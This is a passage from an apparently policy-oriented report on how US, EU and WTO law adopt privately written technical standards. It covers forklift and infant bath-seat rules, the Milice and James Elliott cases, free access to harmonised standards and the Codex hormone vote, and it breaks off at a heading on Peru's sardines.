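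An earlier version of the Pro Codes Act came to a vote in the House of Representatives in July 2024 under a fast-track procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. It fell two votes short, at 248 to 127, according to Congress.wiki's *Pro Codes Act*. The current House bill dates from June 2025, and senators introduced a companion in March 2026. PolicySoup's *Pro Codes Act of 2026* (2026) still listed the Senate bill as in committee that September.

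Standards bodies disagree about the bill. In a statement from Senator Coons's office (2026), the head of the Copyright Alliance warned of a "grave risk" that standards bodies could no longer produce good codes without effective copyright. But ASME (2026) testified against the bill at a House hearing in April, arguing that it would force nonprofits to give their work away. ASME has a point about the drafting, because courts outside the Fifth Circuit have mostly left these copyrights in place, and the bill would make them depend on a new condition. Groups that campaign for free access, such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, also oppose the bill, but because they don't think anyone should own the text of a law.

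The bill might not achieve what its supporters want. Lawyers who favour it point out in Mondaq's *IBR And Fair Use* that it confirms the copyright but does not mention fair use. UpCodes could accept that ASTM owned the standards and still win with the same defence. The lawyers want Congress to rule out fair use when a standards body has met the posting conditions, though they concede that this might raise constitutional problems.

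These disputes all concern people who copy a standard after obtaining it. Public.Resource.Org and others tried to raise a separate question, whether the government has a duty to make the text available, in a case against the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The FCC had proposed a rule incorporating several standards and let the public inspect them in person at its Washington headquarters. The petitioners argued that this prevented meaningful comment on the proposal and violated a statutory condition that incorporated material be "reasonably available". In *Public.Resource.Org, Inc. v. FCC*, the D.C. Circuit dismissed the petition because the petitioners had not shown that they had standing to sue, so it did not decide whether in-person inspection in Washington was enough.

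## Infant products and workplace safety: how US agencies adopt outside standards

The phrase "reasonably available" comes from the Freedom of Information Act. A federal agency must normally print a rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette, before enforcing it. But the Act, at 5 U.S.C. 552(a)(1), lets an agency incorporate an outside standard just by naming it if the standard is reasonably available to the "class of persons affected" and the Director of the Federal Register approves. Congress did not set a maximum price or specify whether the people affected by a rule on baby products include parents as well as manufacturers.

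The Director's regulations, in part 51 of title 1 of the Code of Federal Regulations, limit each approval to one edition: "Future amendments or revisions of the publication are not included." Static reference is therefore the default for federal agencies.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) took the ordinary route with its first rule for infant bath seats, which support a sitting baby in the tub. A 2008 law told CPSC to consult consumer groups, manufacturers and independent experts about the existing voluntary standards for durable infant products, then issue mandatory standards that were either substantially the same or stricter. In September 2009, CPSC proposed a rule based on ASTM's bath-seat standard and invited comments. CPSC's *Safety Standard for Infant Bath Seats* (2010), the final rule, appeared the following June. It required every seat to comply with ASTM F1967-08a,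 the edition ASTM had approved in November 2008, with changes that made it stricter. The Director of the Federal Register approved the reference to ASTM's standard. People could buy a copy of the standard from ASTM or read it at CPSC's office in Bethesda, Maryland, or at the National Archives in Washington. A company that knowingly sold a noncompliant seat risked civil and criminal penalties.

The Director's office now checks such a rule twice. The agency's proposal must summarise the standard and explain how people can get it, and the Director returns proposals that don't. The second check, for formal approval, comes with the final rule.

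### The preference for consensus standards

The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1996 requires agencies to use consensus standards instead of writing their own, unless that would be unlawful or impractical. An agency that writes its own anyway must report its reasons to the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OMB (2016) explains in Circular A-119 how agencies should comply with the Act.

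The circular defines "impractical" broadly enough to cover any standard that would fail to serve the agency's needs, so an agency can refuse a consensus standard it thinks is too weak. If no suitable consensus standard exists, the agency can use another private standard, write its own, or ask a standards organisation to develop one. An agency regulating a field as new as AI would probably have to start with one of these options.

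OMB's advice on public access is less strict. It asks agencies to consider what a standard costs, whether its owner will post a free read-only copy during the comment period, and how much the public needs the text to scrutinise the agency's work. But it says the absence of any one of these factors shouldn't by itself stop an agency from using the standard.

In late August 2026, NIST's *Standards Incorporated by Reference (SIBR) Database* held 20,071 records of incorporation, covering 8,463 different standards. That is fewer than the 23,000 references Bremer cited in 2019, but neither number is exact. The database leaves out some large categories, such as orders to fix faults in particular aircraft, and NIST warns that it may contain errors.

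OMB also wants agencies to check regularly whether the editions they have incorporated are out of date. It suggested a review every three to five years, but some agencies have fallen decades behind.

### OSHA's 1969 forklifts

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates most American workplaces, took many of its first rules from existing standards. Congress wanted the new agency to start quickly, so for two years the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 let OSHA adopt national consensus standards without the usual public comments and hearings, on the theory that the people affected had already agreed to them. The Act took effect on 28 April 1971, and OSHA issued its first large set of rules a month later. Many came from NFPA or from committees that published under ANSI's name. The magazine article *In Search of OSHA* (1977) criticized Congress for mostly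 debating who should set and enforce standards and giving little thought to a policy for future ones.

One of the 1971 rules requires new forklifts to meet the 1969 edition of an ANSI standard. By 2022 the standard had been revised twelve times, and driverless vehicles and rough-terrain forklifts had separate volumes, but OSHA's rule still cited the 1969 edition for all of them. That February, OSHA proposed in the Federal Register (2022) to require the latest editions for newly made trucks. The proposal received only 23 comments. J. J. Keller (2026), a publisher of compliance guides, still listed the update as awaiting a final rule. The update is part of a wider set of planned OSHA revisions covering nearly 200 consensus and industry standards.

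OSHA has preliminarily found that trucks built to any of the later editions protect workers at least as well as those built to the 1969 edition. Manufacturers have typically followed the newer editions, so a truck made in 1990 would usually meet the 1988 one. The old rule has therefore probably done less harm to forklift design than its age suggests. But an employer could still technically break the law by buying a truck that met the newest edition but not the 1969 one. The proposal also covers only design and construction. On building sites, the 1969 edition would continue to govern how employers inspect, maintain and operate their forklifts.

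Adopting so many standards at once caused another problem. OSHA tried to enforce the recommendations in ANSI's documents, marked by "should," as well as the requirements, marked by "shall."

In November 1974 Nick Laboa, a worker at a Utah copper smelter, hung a plank more than ten feet up the side of a tank to repair a leak. The plank had no guardrail, and he fell. Under ANSI's scaffold standard, platforms above ten feet "should" have guardrails, but OSHA had changed the word to "shall" when it adopted the text. OSHA cited the smelter's owner, and an administrative judge imposed a $350 fine, but a federal appeals court rejected the guardrail charge. In *Usery v. Kennecott Copper Corporation*, Judge Barrett (1977) reasoned that Congress had let OSHA skip the usual procedure only for standards that the people affected had already agreed on. They had agreed to recommend guardrails, so OSHA could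 not make guardrails mandatory without a rulemaking.

OSHA lost again the next year over a rule based on a 1967 crane code. This time the rule did say that owners "should" modify their old cranes, but OSHA enforced it as if it said "shall". Chief Judge Seitz (1978), in *Marshall v. Pittsburgh-Des Moines Steel Company*, treated this as equivalent to changing the word itself. Committee members may agree to a recommendation that they would oppose as a legal requirement.

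The recommendations that remained in OSHA's rules could protect employers from penalties. OSHA has a general power to penalise employers for serious hazards that their industry recognises. But the commission that hears employers' appeals ruled that OSHA could not use this power against a hazard while its rules contained a "should" provision on the same hazard, and OSHA could not enforce that provision either. In 1982 OSHA proposed to delete 194 provisions, nearly all of them advisory. Its *Revocation of Advisory and Repetitive Standards* (1984) removed 153 and kept 41, because employers relied on them for guidance or because other rules made no sense without them. OSHA acknowledged that it still could not enforce those 41. Some mistakes from the 1970s lasted much longer. The US Department of Labor's *Powered Industrial Trucks* (2003) deleted a rule about lifting people with forklifts, which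 OSHA had wrongly created from a non-mandatory provision.

### Automatic updates for infant products

Congress gave CPSC a different system for durable infant products. When a standards body revises a standard that CPSC has adopted, the body must notify the agency. CPSC then has 90 days to reject the revision, and may do so only if it finds that the revision does not improve the product's safety. Otherwise the revision becomes federal law 180 days after the notification, unless CPSC sets a later date.

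CPSC's regulation still names a dated edition, as the Director's rules require, but under the statute a newer edition can become binding before anyone edits the regulation. A government member of the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies agency procedure, described the 2019 bath-seat rule as correcting an "outdated citation". Without that rule, the regulation would still have named the 2013 edition while manufacturers had to follow the 2019 one.

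ASTM has revised the bath-seat standard five times since CPSC first adopted it:

| ASTM edition | How it became federal law |
|---|---|
| 2008 | CPSC proposed a rule on 3 September 2009 and published the final version on 4 June 2010 |
| 2012 | CPSC published the update on 31 July 2012 |
| 2013 | CPSC published the update on 9 December 2013 |
| 2018 | It didn't, because ASTM never notified CPSC |
| 2019 | ASTM notified CPSC in June 2019, and the edition took effect on 22 December |
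| 2024 | ASTM notified CPSC on 8 July 2024, and the edition took effect on 4 January 2025 |

The missing notification in 2018 did little harm, since the 2019 edition included the same changes. But it shows that the standards body decides when the 180 days begin. Other infant products have similar gaps. ASTM revised its infant swing standard seven times after 2012, and five of those revisions became law, according to CPSC.

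The 2024 revision changed how laboratories test whether a bath seat will tip over. Some seats attach to the tub with suction cups, which grip a smooth surface better than one covered with rough anti-slip strips. The 2019 edition could be read as letting the manufacturer choose the test surface, so a seat labelled "only for use on smooth surfaces" might avoid the harder test. The new edition requires tests on both surfaces for any seat that touches the bottom of the tub. ASTM also rewrote its description of the test tub, because shops no longer sold the one in the 2019 edition and new laboratories could not have qualified without it.

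OMB advises in its circular that test methods "primarily empirical in their formulation" ordinarily need less scrutiny than standards that involve more judgement. The bath-seat test is a reason for caution about this advice, since whether a seat passed could depend on the surface chosen for the test.

CPSC's *Safety Standard for Infant Bath Seats* (2024) gives the dates of each step in adopting a revised ASTM standard. That summer, ten days after ASTM's notification, CPSC asked the public whether the revision improved safety, and nobody replied. On 17 September the commissioners voted 5–0 to let the revision take effect. CPSC's 90 days to reject it ended on 6 October. Three days later, CPSC published the rule and invited comments until 8 November. It explained that comments would not change the standard, because ASTM's revision would become law even if CPSC did nothing.

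During those 90 days, CPSC can block a revision but cannot edit it. This veto keeps a public agency formally in charge, which matters because the Constitution limits how much governmental power Congress may give private bodies.

### Milice v. CPSC

Lisa Milice was expecting a baby when CPSC adopted the 2019 edition. She and her lawyers asked the agency's staff how they could inspect the standard, and the staff told them to buy it from ASTM. Her lawyers came from the New Civil Liberties Alliance, which brings cases against federal agencies. *Petitioner's Opening Brief* (Strauss, Chenoweth and colleagues, 2021) presents her case. Peter Strauss, a law professor, has criticised charging people to read binding law.

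In October 2019, before Milice sued, the Alliance wrote to CPSC to complain that the agency was hiding binding law "behind a paywall" and to ask it to print the text in the official regulations. CPSC replied in February 2020 that it had no power to do so, because Congress allowed it to reject a revision only on safety grounds and ASTM's copyright prevented it from publishing the text without permission. The first reason is weak, because CPSC can print a standard without rejecting it. The copyright was a more serious obstacle, but Milice answered that CPSC could negotiate a licence, pay ASTM compensation or contest the copyright in court.

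In court, CPSC argued that people could read the standard at a government office, buy it for $56, or view it on ASTM's website without copying or printing it. Milice and one of her lawyers described failed attempts to read it in Bethesda. The dispute was largely about whether the law had to be available to parents as well as manufacturers. ANSI and other standards bodies filed a brief supporting CPSC. Nina Mendelson and other law professors filed one supporting neither side.

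In *Milice v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2021), the D.C. Circuit dismissed the case without reaching the question, because Milice had sued too late. Challenges to these standards must reach the court within 60 days of promulgation, which the judges took to mean publication in the Federal Register. Milice had filed after 153 days. Neither she nor CPSC had raised the deadline, but ASTM pointed it out a month before the hearing.

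The deadline makes it hard to challenge an update. Milice's lawyers argued that the 60 days should start when CPSC rejected the Alliance's comment, which happened 139 days after publication. Anyone who waits for the agency to answer a comment may therefore lose the right to sue. The ruling left the legal meaning of "reasonably available" uncertain. Access to the bath-seat standard has improved a little, since the regulation, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for infant bath seats* (2024), now gives the address of ASTM's free read-only copy.

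### The price of public control

Under a static reference, the law does not weaken when a committee weakens its standard. People who would have to pay for a stricter edition can object before it binds them, and the agency can weigh their objections. OMB accepts that an agency may reasonably keep an old edition if the new one's benefits would not justify its added costs. CPSC cannot refuse an infant-product revision on those grounds, because safety is the only criterion in the statute.

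OSHA's forklift case suggests that an agency can go decades without adopting new editions of a standard, even when it thinks they are at least as safe as the old one. Under CPSC's automatic updates, a revision can become law even if staff are too busy to examine it properly. Both systems need an agency with enough expert staff. Whether an outdated standard is worse than an unexamined new one depends partly on how quickly the standard goes out of date. A forklift test from 1969 may still catch some dangerous forklifts, while a test of AI models could be obsolete within a year.

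The main rules on incorporation did not change in 2025 or the first half of 2026. As of mid-August 2026, the Director's regulations had not been amended since 2022, and in May OMB still listed the 2016 circular as current. CPSC has continued to update its infant-product rules. In February, CPSC (2026) adopted ASTM's latest standard for crib mattresses, and in May it announced that a new edition of the toddler-bed standard would take effect on 29 August. Also in May, the D.C. Circuit (2026) rejected a challenge to a rule that had added infant support cushions to the list of durable infant products.

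Repealing a rule has become easier, however. According to the National Law Review's *Trump Administration Issues New Guidance to Boost Deregulatory Initiatives* (2025), OMB now aims to review deregulatory actions within 28 days, or 14 for simpler ones, and has told agencies to skip public comment when they repeal rules that are "facially unlawful". In July 2025 OSHA (2025) proposed abolishing its lighting requirements for construction sites, which refer employers to a lighting standard from 1965, and invited public comment on the proposal. An agency whose rules cite an obsolete edition of a standard may now find it quicker to delete the requirement than to update it.

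## European product law and its harmonised standards

American regulators usually make a standard compulsory and then have to update the law when the standard changes. Since 1985 the European Union has mostly left product standards voluntary, while giving companies strong reasons to follow them.

Before then, European governments tried to write technical specifications into the legislation itself. Differing national safety rules kept foreign goods out, so the member states negotiated common laws product by product. A 1978 law deals only with the driver's seats of tractors. Ministers had to agree unanimously, so one government could block a whole law over a single measurement.

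In 1979 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, reduced the need for common product rules. It ruled that Germany could not keep out a French liqueur, Cassis de Dijon, just because it contained less alcohol than German law required. In general, a country had to admit goods that another member state allowed. But governments could exclude a product to protect health or safety, so Europe still needed common rules on those subjects.

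In May 1985 the member states' ministers passed a resolution that divided the work of regulating products between legislators and standards bodies. Legislators would set the "essential requirements", the results a product must achieve to be safe, and standards bodies would write the technical specifications. The specifications would stay voluntary, but national authorities had to presume that a product built to them also met the law. The EU called this the New Approach. In 2008 it added stricter rules for testing bodies and market inspections and renamed the system the New Legislative Framework, but legislators and standards bodies kept the same roles.

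### How a toy standard gets its legal effect

Under the EU's 2009 toy safety directive, no part that comes off a two-year-old's teddy bear may be small enough for a child to swallow or inhale. A European standard, EN 71-1, rather than the directive itself, specifies how firmly the maker must attach the eyes. A laboratory pulls on a typical eye for ten seconds with a force of 90 newtons, about the weight of nine kilograms. If the eye comes off, it must be too big to fit inside a cylinder 31.7 millimetres across, roughly the width of a small child's throat.

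The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* governs harmonised standards, which the European Commission, the EU's executive, must first request. *Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Sweden's trade agency, Kommerskollegium, describes how the Commission makes a request. It consults interested groups on a draft and revises it, then must get the member states' approval. The final request lists the legal requirements that the standard should support and sets a deadline. The Commission sends it to one or more of three standards bodies: CENELEC for electrical goods, ETSI for telecommunications and CEN for most other products, including toys. They have a month to accept or refuse.

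At CEN, a committee of delegations from national standards bodies writes the draft. Groups representing consumers, trade unions, small businesses and environmental causes can join the discussion but have no vote. An annex links the draft's clauses to the legal requirements they are meant to satisfy, and independent consultants appointed by the Commission check these links. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* warns that vague links weaken the presumption of conformity and make lawsuits more likely.

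The national bodies collect public comments on the draft and later vote on the final text. It passes if at least 55% of the bodies that vote are in favour and their countries have at least 65% of the voting countries' population. CEN and CENELEC have members in 34 countries. Seven of these are outside the EU, including Britain, whose national body, BSI, still votes on standards that support EU law. Once a standard passes, every member, including those that voted against it, must publish it at home and withdraw any conflicting national standard.

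The Commission compares the finished text with its request. If the text is satisfactory, the regulation requires the Commission to cite it "without delay" in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. The citation gives the standard's number, title and date, but not its contents. From then on, the toymaker can test the bear against EN 71-1, sign a declaration and attach the CE mark, which allows it to sell the bear throughout the EU. An inspector can still take the bear off the market, but needs evidence that it is unsafe despite meeting the standard.

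The citation is a static reference, so a revised EN 71-1 gives no presumption of conformity until the Commission cites it too.

### Why companies follow voluntary standards

A toymaker that does not follow EN 71-1 must pay a notified body, an outside assessor designated by a government, to examine a sample. A toymaker that follows cited standards covering all the relevant requirements can check its toys itself. Departing from the standards therefore adds a cost, which small firms with no laboratory will find hardest to afford.

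Customers can add to the pressure, as in a German case about a private, non-harmonised standard. Fra.bo, an Italian company, made copper fittings for water pipes. A German association, DVGW, cancelled the company's certificate because Fra.bo had not supplied the results of a 3,000-hour test that DVGW had added to its standard. German law let Fra.bo prove its fittings safe by other means, but almost all German customers bought only certified ones. In 2012 the Court of Justice held that DVGW had to respect the EU's rules on free movement of goods, because in practice it controlled access to the German market. Harm Schepel, a law professor who has written about the case, is among the scholars who think companies have little real choice about following such standards.

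### Delays and corrections

The Council of the European Union's *Towards a future-proof EU Standardisation Regulation* (2025), a presentation to national officials, reports that the whole process takes six years on average and calls this "much too slow". Drafting and consensus-building take about three of those years, according to the Product Compliance Institute (2025). ISO allows roughly the same time for an entire project. The other three years are apparently spent preparing the request, checking the text and citing it. *Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives*, by the German occupational safety body KAN, reports that the Commission counts slow standard-setting among the "Terrible Ten" barriers to trade within the EU.

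If standards are delayed, a new product law can take effect before any standard for it exists. Companies must then meet the law's essential requirements without an agreed test, and Kommerskollegium notes that they often face costly outside assessments.

If a cited standard turns out to be too weak, a member state or the European Parliament can make a formal objection. Consumer groups and companies cannot, so they must persuade a government to object for them. The Commission consults a committee of member states and can then withdraw the citation or restrict it to part of the standard. Germany, for example, objected to a standard for earth-moving machines after people had died, because drivers of machines that met the standard could not see enough of the ground around them. In 2015 the Commission cited the standard but excluded its section on visibility.

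A restriction like that removes the presumption of conformity without replacing it. Manufacturers of earth-moving machines still had to make them safe and find their own way to show that drivers could see enough. The Commission has much the same problem as America's CPSC, which can block a revised infant-product standard but can't edit it.

The Commission can fill the gap with "common specifications", which are technical rules that it adopts as a legal act. Like harmonised standards, they give a presumption of conformity. Ten product laws already allow this, according to Kommerskollegium, and in 2025 the Commission proposed allowing it in sixteen more. The proposal was still under negotiation in March 2026, when the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) set out the institutions' positions side by side.

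Kommerskollegium supports common specifications only in well-defined exceptional cases. It objects that the proposal does not clearly require the Commission to try for a harmonised standard first, and does not say who would draft the specifications or whom they would consult. Having common specifications as a fallback gives the Commission some leverage over a slow or uncooperative standards body. But the Commission has far fewer engineers than the committees it would replace, so it would probably have to borrow from existing standards or hire outside experts.

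### James Elliott and the cracked floors

The Court of Justice ruled in *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016) that harmonised standards fall within the jurisdiction of the EU's courts. For years before that, lawyers could argue that the standards were private documents outside that jurisdiction.

James Elliott built a youth centre in Dublin, using crushed rock from Irish Asphalt under the floors. The rock contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell, and the floors and ceilings cracked. Elliott sued for breach of contract. The rock was supposed to meet an Irish standard that reproduced a harmonised European one. Ireland's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether the Court of Justice had the power to interpret a text written by CEN.

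The Court held that the standard formed part of EU law because it determined which products received the presumption of conformity. A private body had written it, but the Commission had requested the work, managed and monitored it, and published the reference that gave the standard its legal effect. The Court treated the standard as a measure that implemented the legislation.

The ruling did little to help Elliott's own claim. The presumption existed to let building materials move freely between countries, so it did not settle whether the rock was good enough under a contract between two Irish companies. The ruling had a larger effect on the Commission, which now had to answer for the content of privately written law. The Commission began to check standards more strictly before citing them, and industry groups blamed the checks for a growing backlog.

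### May a private committee make these choices?

The main constitutional objection to the system comes from a much older case. In the 1950s the High Authority, a forerunner of the Commission, let two private bodies in Brussels run a fund that subsidised imported scrap with charges on steelmakers. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, challenged the sum the High Authority demanded, and the Court of Justice ruled in its favour in 1958. It held that a European institution could delegate clearly defined executive tasks under its supervision, but not a wide discretion to choose between policy aims. The institution also could not exempt the private body from duties that bound the institution itself, such as giving reasons and submitting to review by the courts.

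Critics argue that harmonised standards break this rule. When a committee requires a toy bear's eye to withstand a pull of 90 newtons instead of 120, it settles a technical detail but also decides how much risk of choking is acceptable for the sake of cheaper toys. Parents cannot sue CEN over that number in the EU's courts, and CEN does not have to publish reasons for it as a legislator or agency might.

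The usual defence is that the Commission has delegated no power, because CEN writes a voluntary document and the Commission decides what to request and whether to cite the result. The reasoning in *James Elliott* supports this defence, and the Court has never struck down a harmonised standard under *Meroni*.

The strength of the defence depends on what the Commission checks. A consultant can easily confirm that EN 71-1 contains a test for loose eyes, but judging whether 90 newtons is enough requires injury data and knowledge of how toys are made, which the committee is more likely to have. The Commission would have real control if it repeated that work for every standard, but the process would take even longer. The consumer group ANEC proposes a middle course. CEN and CENELEC's *ANEC's position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012* reports that ANEC wants a permanent team of experts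 from several fields inside the Commission to replace the consultants. ANEC also wants the Commission to keep final responsibility for whether standards comply with EU law and fundamental rights.

Legal scholars disagree about how far private bodies can justify their own power. In *The Constitution of Private Governance* (2005), Schepel argued that standards bodies had developed rules resembling those of public law, including openness, consensus and a right of appeal, and that courts could hold them to these rules. Rob van Gestel and Hans-W. Micklitz put more weight on outside scrutiny, and in a 2013 article described judges as breaking into the "club house" of private standardisation. If the procedure justifies a standard, it matters a great deal who can take part.

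Manufacturers can send engineers to committee meetings as part of their jobs. ANEC has to cover thousands of products with a small staff, and the European Trade Union Confederation has a similar problem with machinery standards. The EU subsidises both, but at CEN they can only comment and try to persuade national delegations. A national delegation may include a consumer expert, but small countries may struggle to find one willing to work unpaid on toy tests.

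At ETSI, companies are members and vote directly. In 2022 the EU changed the 2012 regulation so that only national standards bodies could make ETSI's main decisions on standards requested by the Commission, including whether to accept a request and whether to adopt the resulting standard. This reduced the direct power of large foreign companies but did not give consumers or unions a vote. The complaint about closed drafting has since spread from physical products to AI. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) concerns the committees working on AI standards.

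### The right to read harmonised standards

In 2018 Public.Resource.Org, the American nonprofit that was fighting ASTM in court in the US, and an Irish group, Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards. Three were about toys, including chemistry sets, and the fourth was a test for nickel that wears off coated objects. The Commission refused on the grounds that disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN, which claimed copyright. A lower EU court upheld the refusal in 2021.

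On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned the Commission's refusal to disclose harmonised standards. The EU's law on access to documents lets the Commission withhold a document to protect commercial interests, unless there is an "overriding public interest" in disclosure. The Court found such an interest because harmonised standards form part of EU law, as it had held in *James Elliott*, and the rule of law requires that everyone have free access to the law. People may need a standard to learn what the law expects of them, or to check whether a product they have bought complies. The Court rejected the argument that the standards were merely voluntary, because the presumption of conformity gave them legal effects. It added that EU legislation made the test method for nickel compulsory.

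The Court did not decide whether the standards were under copyright, and CEN and CENELEC (2026) still maintain that it left their copyright protection untouched. A right to read a standard is also narrower than a right to republish it. In the American cases, courts let a website copy standards as fair use, while the European ruling requires a public institution to show them to people who ask.

An EU directive limits the tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide that cigarettes may emit, and requires laboratories to measure them by ISO methods. A Dutch foundation that campaigns against youth smoking objected that the ISO method does not properly account for smokers partly blocking the filter when they hold a cigarette. In 2022 the Court of Justice held that ISO standards that the EU had not published in its Official Journal could not bind the general public. A Dutch court then ruled that the standards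 could not be enforced against the foundation.

The case came back to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which gave judgment on 21 April. According to the Court's summary, *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026), access to such standards must be general, effective, free and non-discriminatory, and the EU must bear the cost. But the foundation had seen the official text of the ISO method, so it could not insist on another way of measuring.

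### The dispute with ISO and IEC

By March 2025 the Commission had received around 350 requests for access to about 500 standards, according to figures presented to the Council of the European Union. People can read these standards on websites run by the Commission and the national standards bodies.

Many of those bodies get part of their income from selling standards. Kanevskaia (2024), in *Is it really all about the money?*, expects the ruling to have serious consequences for organisations that finance their work this way. ETSI has long operated without sales income. It puts its standards online for free, as CircleID's *Recent Advancements in the Rights to Public Knowledge* points out, and relies largely on members' fees. But CEN and CENELEC could not simply copy ETSI, because many of their standards reproduce ISO or IEC texts that they do not own.

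ISO and IEC sued the Commission in December 2024. According to the notice *Case T-631/24* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025), they argue that the Commission should have consulted them before disclosing anything, considered separately whether the public interest extends to international standards, and assessed the harm to international relations. The EU's courts had apparently not decided the case by late 2026.

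The two organisations' control over their texts gives them more leverage than the lawsuit does. According to Kommerskollegium, the Commission has received no harmonised standards based on ISO or IEC texts for citation since March 2024. A manufacturer that follows the newest international standard may therefore have no presumption of conformity in Europe. Kommerskollegium expects the shortage to push the Commission towards common specifications. But these would not settle the copyright question, because the Commission would have to either copy the ISO and IEC texts or write different ones, and different texts would make European rules diverge from those elsewhere.

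### The 2026 proposal

In October 2026 the Commission proposed a regulation to replace the 2012 standardisation regulation. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) lists among the reasons uncertainty about the legal status of harmonised standards, the rise of common specifications and the difficulty of keeping up with software. The Commission hopes to cut the average time for a standard from six years to four, and expects companies to save about €300 million a year.

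The proposal would set firmer deadlines and clarify when the Commission may fall back on common specifications. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) adds that companies could rely on interim documents while a full standard was being prepared. The Commission could also send some requests to bodies other than CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, as Eunews' *Technical standards for businesses* (2026) explains. This would weaken the three organisations' control over the system, and might help in fields where the best experts work elsewhere. A drafter's rules on voting and openness would also matter more, because the Commission could choose which body drafts a standard.

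Small businesses have been among the first to object, even though the proposal strengthens the duty to include them and requires national bodies to lower their costs of taking part. Their association, SMEunited, warned in EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) that the text could limit small firms to work on standards that support EU legislation. In December, SMEunited and two other groups used SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) to ask for stronger representation. ANEC had already warned that faster procedures should not make the process less inclusive.

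The proposal would also put harmonised standards in free online repositories. About 3,650 of some 27,000 European standards are harmonised, according to Gândul's *UE vrea să taie 300 milioane de euro pe an din costurile*, a Romanian news report. The European Parliament and the member states still have to approve the plan. Free repositories alone would not persuade ISO and IEC to let Europe cite their standards again, because the two organisations are fighting free disclosure. The cigarette ruling makes the EU responsible for the cost of access, which suggests that the EU may have to pay ISO and IEC.

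## World trade law: how food and product standards came to bind states

If the European Union replaced ISO and IEC texts with different rules of its own, other countries could challenge those rules under world trade law. The World Trade Organization (WTO) has 166 members, and since 1995 its treaties have required governments to base their product rules on international standards where these exist. A government that departs from such a standard may have to defend its choice in a trade dispute.

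An earlier treaty, the Standards Code of 1979, contained a similar duty but had only 32 signatories, according to UNCTAD's *Technical Barriers to Trade*. To join the WTO, countries had to accept a whole package of agreements that included the Code's successor, the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade. The package also ended the losing country's power to veto a ruling, which WTO members can now reject only if all of them agree, including the winner.

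Marceau and Trachtman, two specialists in trade law, say the WTO agreements incorporate outside norms by reference. The reference is in effect dynamic, because it covers standards written after the treaty.

### What a government must show

Article 2.4 of the technical barriers agreement, part of the WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, requires governments to use the relevant international standard "as a basis for" compulsory product rules, even if the standard is not quite finished. It allows them to depart from a standard that would be "ineffective or inappropriate" for a legitimate objective, for instance because of the country's climate or a fundamental technological problem. Legitimate objectives under Article 2.2 include national security, health, safety and the prevention of deception.

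Under Article 2.5, WTO judges presume that a rule is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade if it serves one of the objectives named in Article 2.2 and complies with an international standard. A complaining country can still try to prove otherwise. The article also requires a government to explain its rule if another member asks.

Food safety has its own treaty, the WTO's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures*. It names the Codex Alimentarius Commission, a food standards body run by two United Nations agencies, as a source of international standards. Governments must base food safety measures on these standards, and a measure that conforms to them counts as necessary to protect health. A government may be stricter if it has a "scientific justification", which means it has examined the evidence and found the standard too weak for the level of protection it wants.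 It must also base the stricter measure on a risk assessment. When the evidence is insufficient, it can act provisionally, but it must look for more evidence and review the measure within a reasonable time.

### The hormone vote

Codex had been publishing food standards since the 1960s, and governments could ignore them. In July 1995, six months after the WTO agreements took effect, Codex members met in Rome to consider residue limits for five hormones that make cattle grow faster. The European Union banned these hormones, while the United States and Canada wanted to sell beef from treated cattle there.

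At the session (reported in Codex Alimentarius Commission, 1995), Spain, on behalf of the EU countries, proposed postponing the decision until after a scientific conference later that year. The proposal failed by 31 votes to 28. The United States then asked for a secret ballot, and the limits passed by 33 votes to 29, with seven abstentions. If two supporters had voted against the limits, the vote would have been tied. The European Community's observer protested that the secrecy contradicted Codex's promise of more transparency and said that Europe might rethink its participation, although several European governments distanced themselves from the threat.

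That October a British minister told Parliament that Codex limits were not binding on member countries (Hansard, *HC Deb 24 October 1995*). This was formally true, but the next year the United States and Canada challenged Europe's ban at the WTO, using the new limits as part of their case.

The dispute panel ruled against Europe in 1997. It reasoned that a measure "based on" a Codex standard had to conform to it, which would have made the limits close to compulsory. The WTO's Appellate Body, which reviewed panels' legal reasoning, rejected this in January 1998, holding that a government could base a measure on a standard while adopting only some of its elements. It also recognised each government's right to choose its own level of protection, as the University of Reading's food law service reported at the time.

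Europe still lost, because its ban did not rest on an adequate risk assessment. The studies it relied on examined the hormones' general dangers, not specifically the residues in meat from treated cattle. In 1999 the United States and Canada won permission to put 100% duties on European exports worth US$116.8 million and C$11.3 million a year, according to The Cattle Site's *WTO Dispute on Hormone-treated Meat*. Europe accepted the duties and kept the ban. A WTO ruling can make it expensive for a government to depart from a standard, but it cannot strike down the government's law.

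The new legal stakes also changed how Codex worked. Burkard (2017), in *The Ractopamine Dispute in the Codex Alimentarius Commission*, compares the early Codex to a club of senior food safety officials who tried to agree. Since 1995, he argues, the prospect of trade disputes has overshadowed its meetings, and majority votes have become more common. In 2012, Codex adopted limits for ractopamine, another growth promoter, by 69 votes to 67. This time the EU asked for a secret ballot, according to the American delegate's report, published by the USDA (2012). Codex later voted on a similar drug, zilpaterol, after years of debate, as Jukes (2023) reports in *Maximum residue limits for zilpaterol adopted by Codex Alimentarius Commission*.

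When the Codex Alimentarius Commission adopted broad guidelines by 46 votes to 16, the American delegation objected that countries had not had the chance to consider the guidelines' legal effect under the WTO agreements. Delegates to a technical committee may be less willing to compromise once their text can be used to justify trade sanctions.

### Peru's sardines

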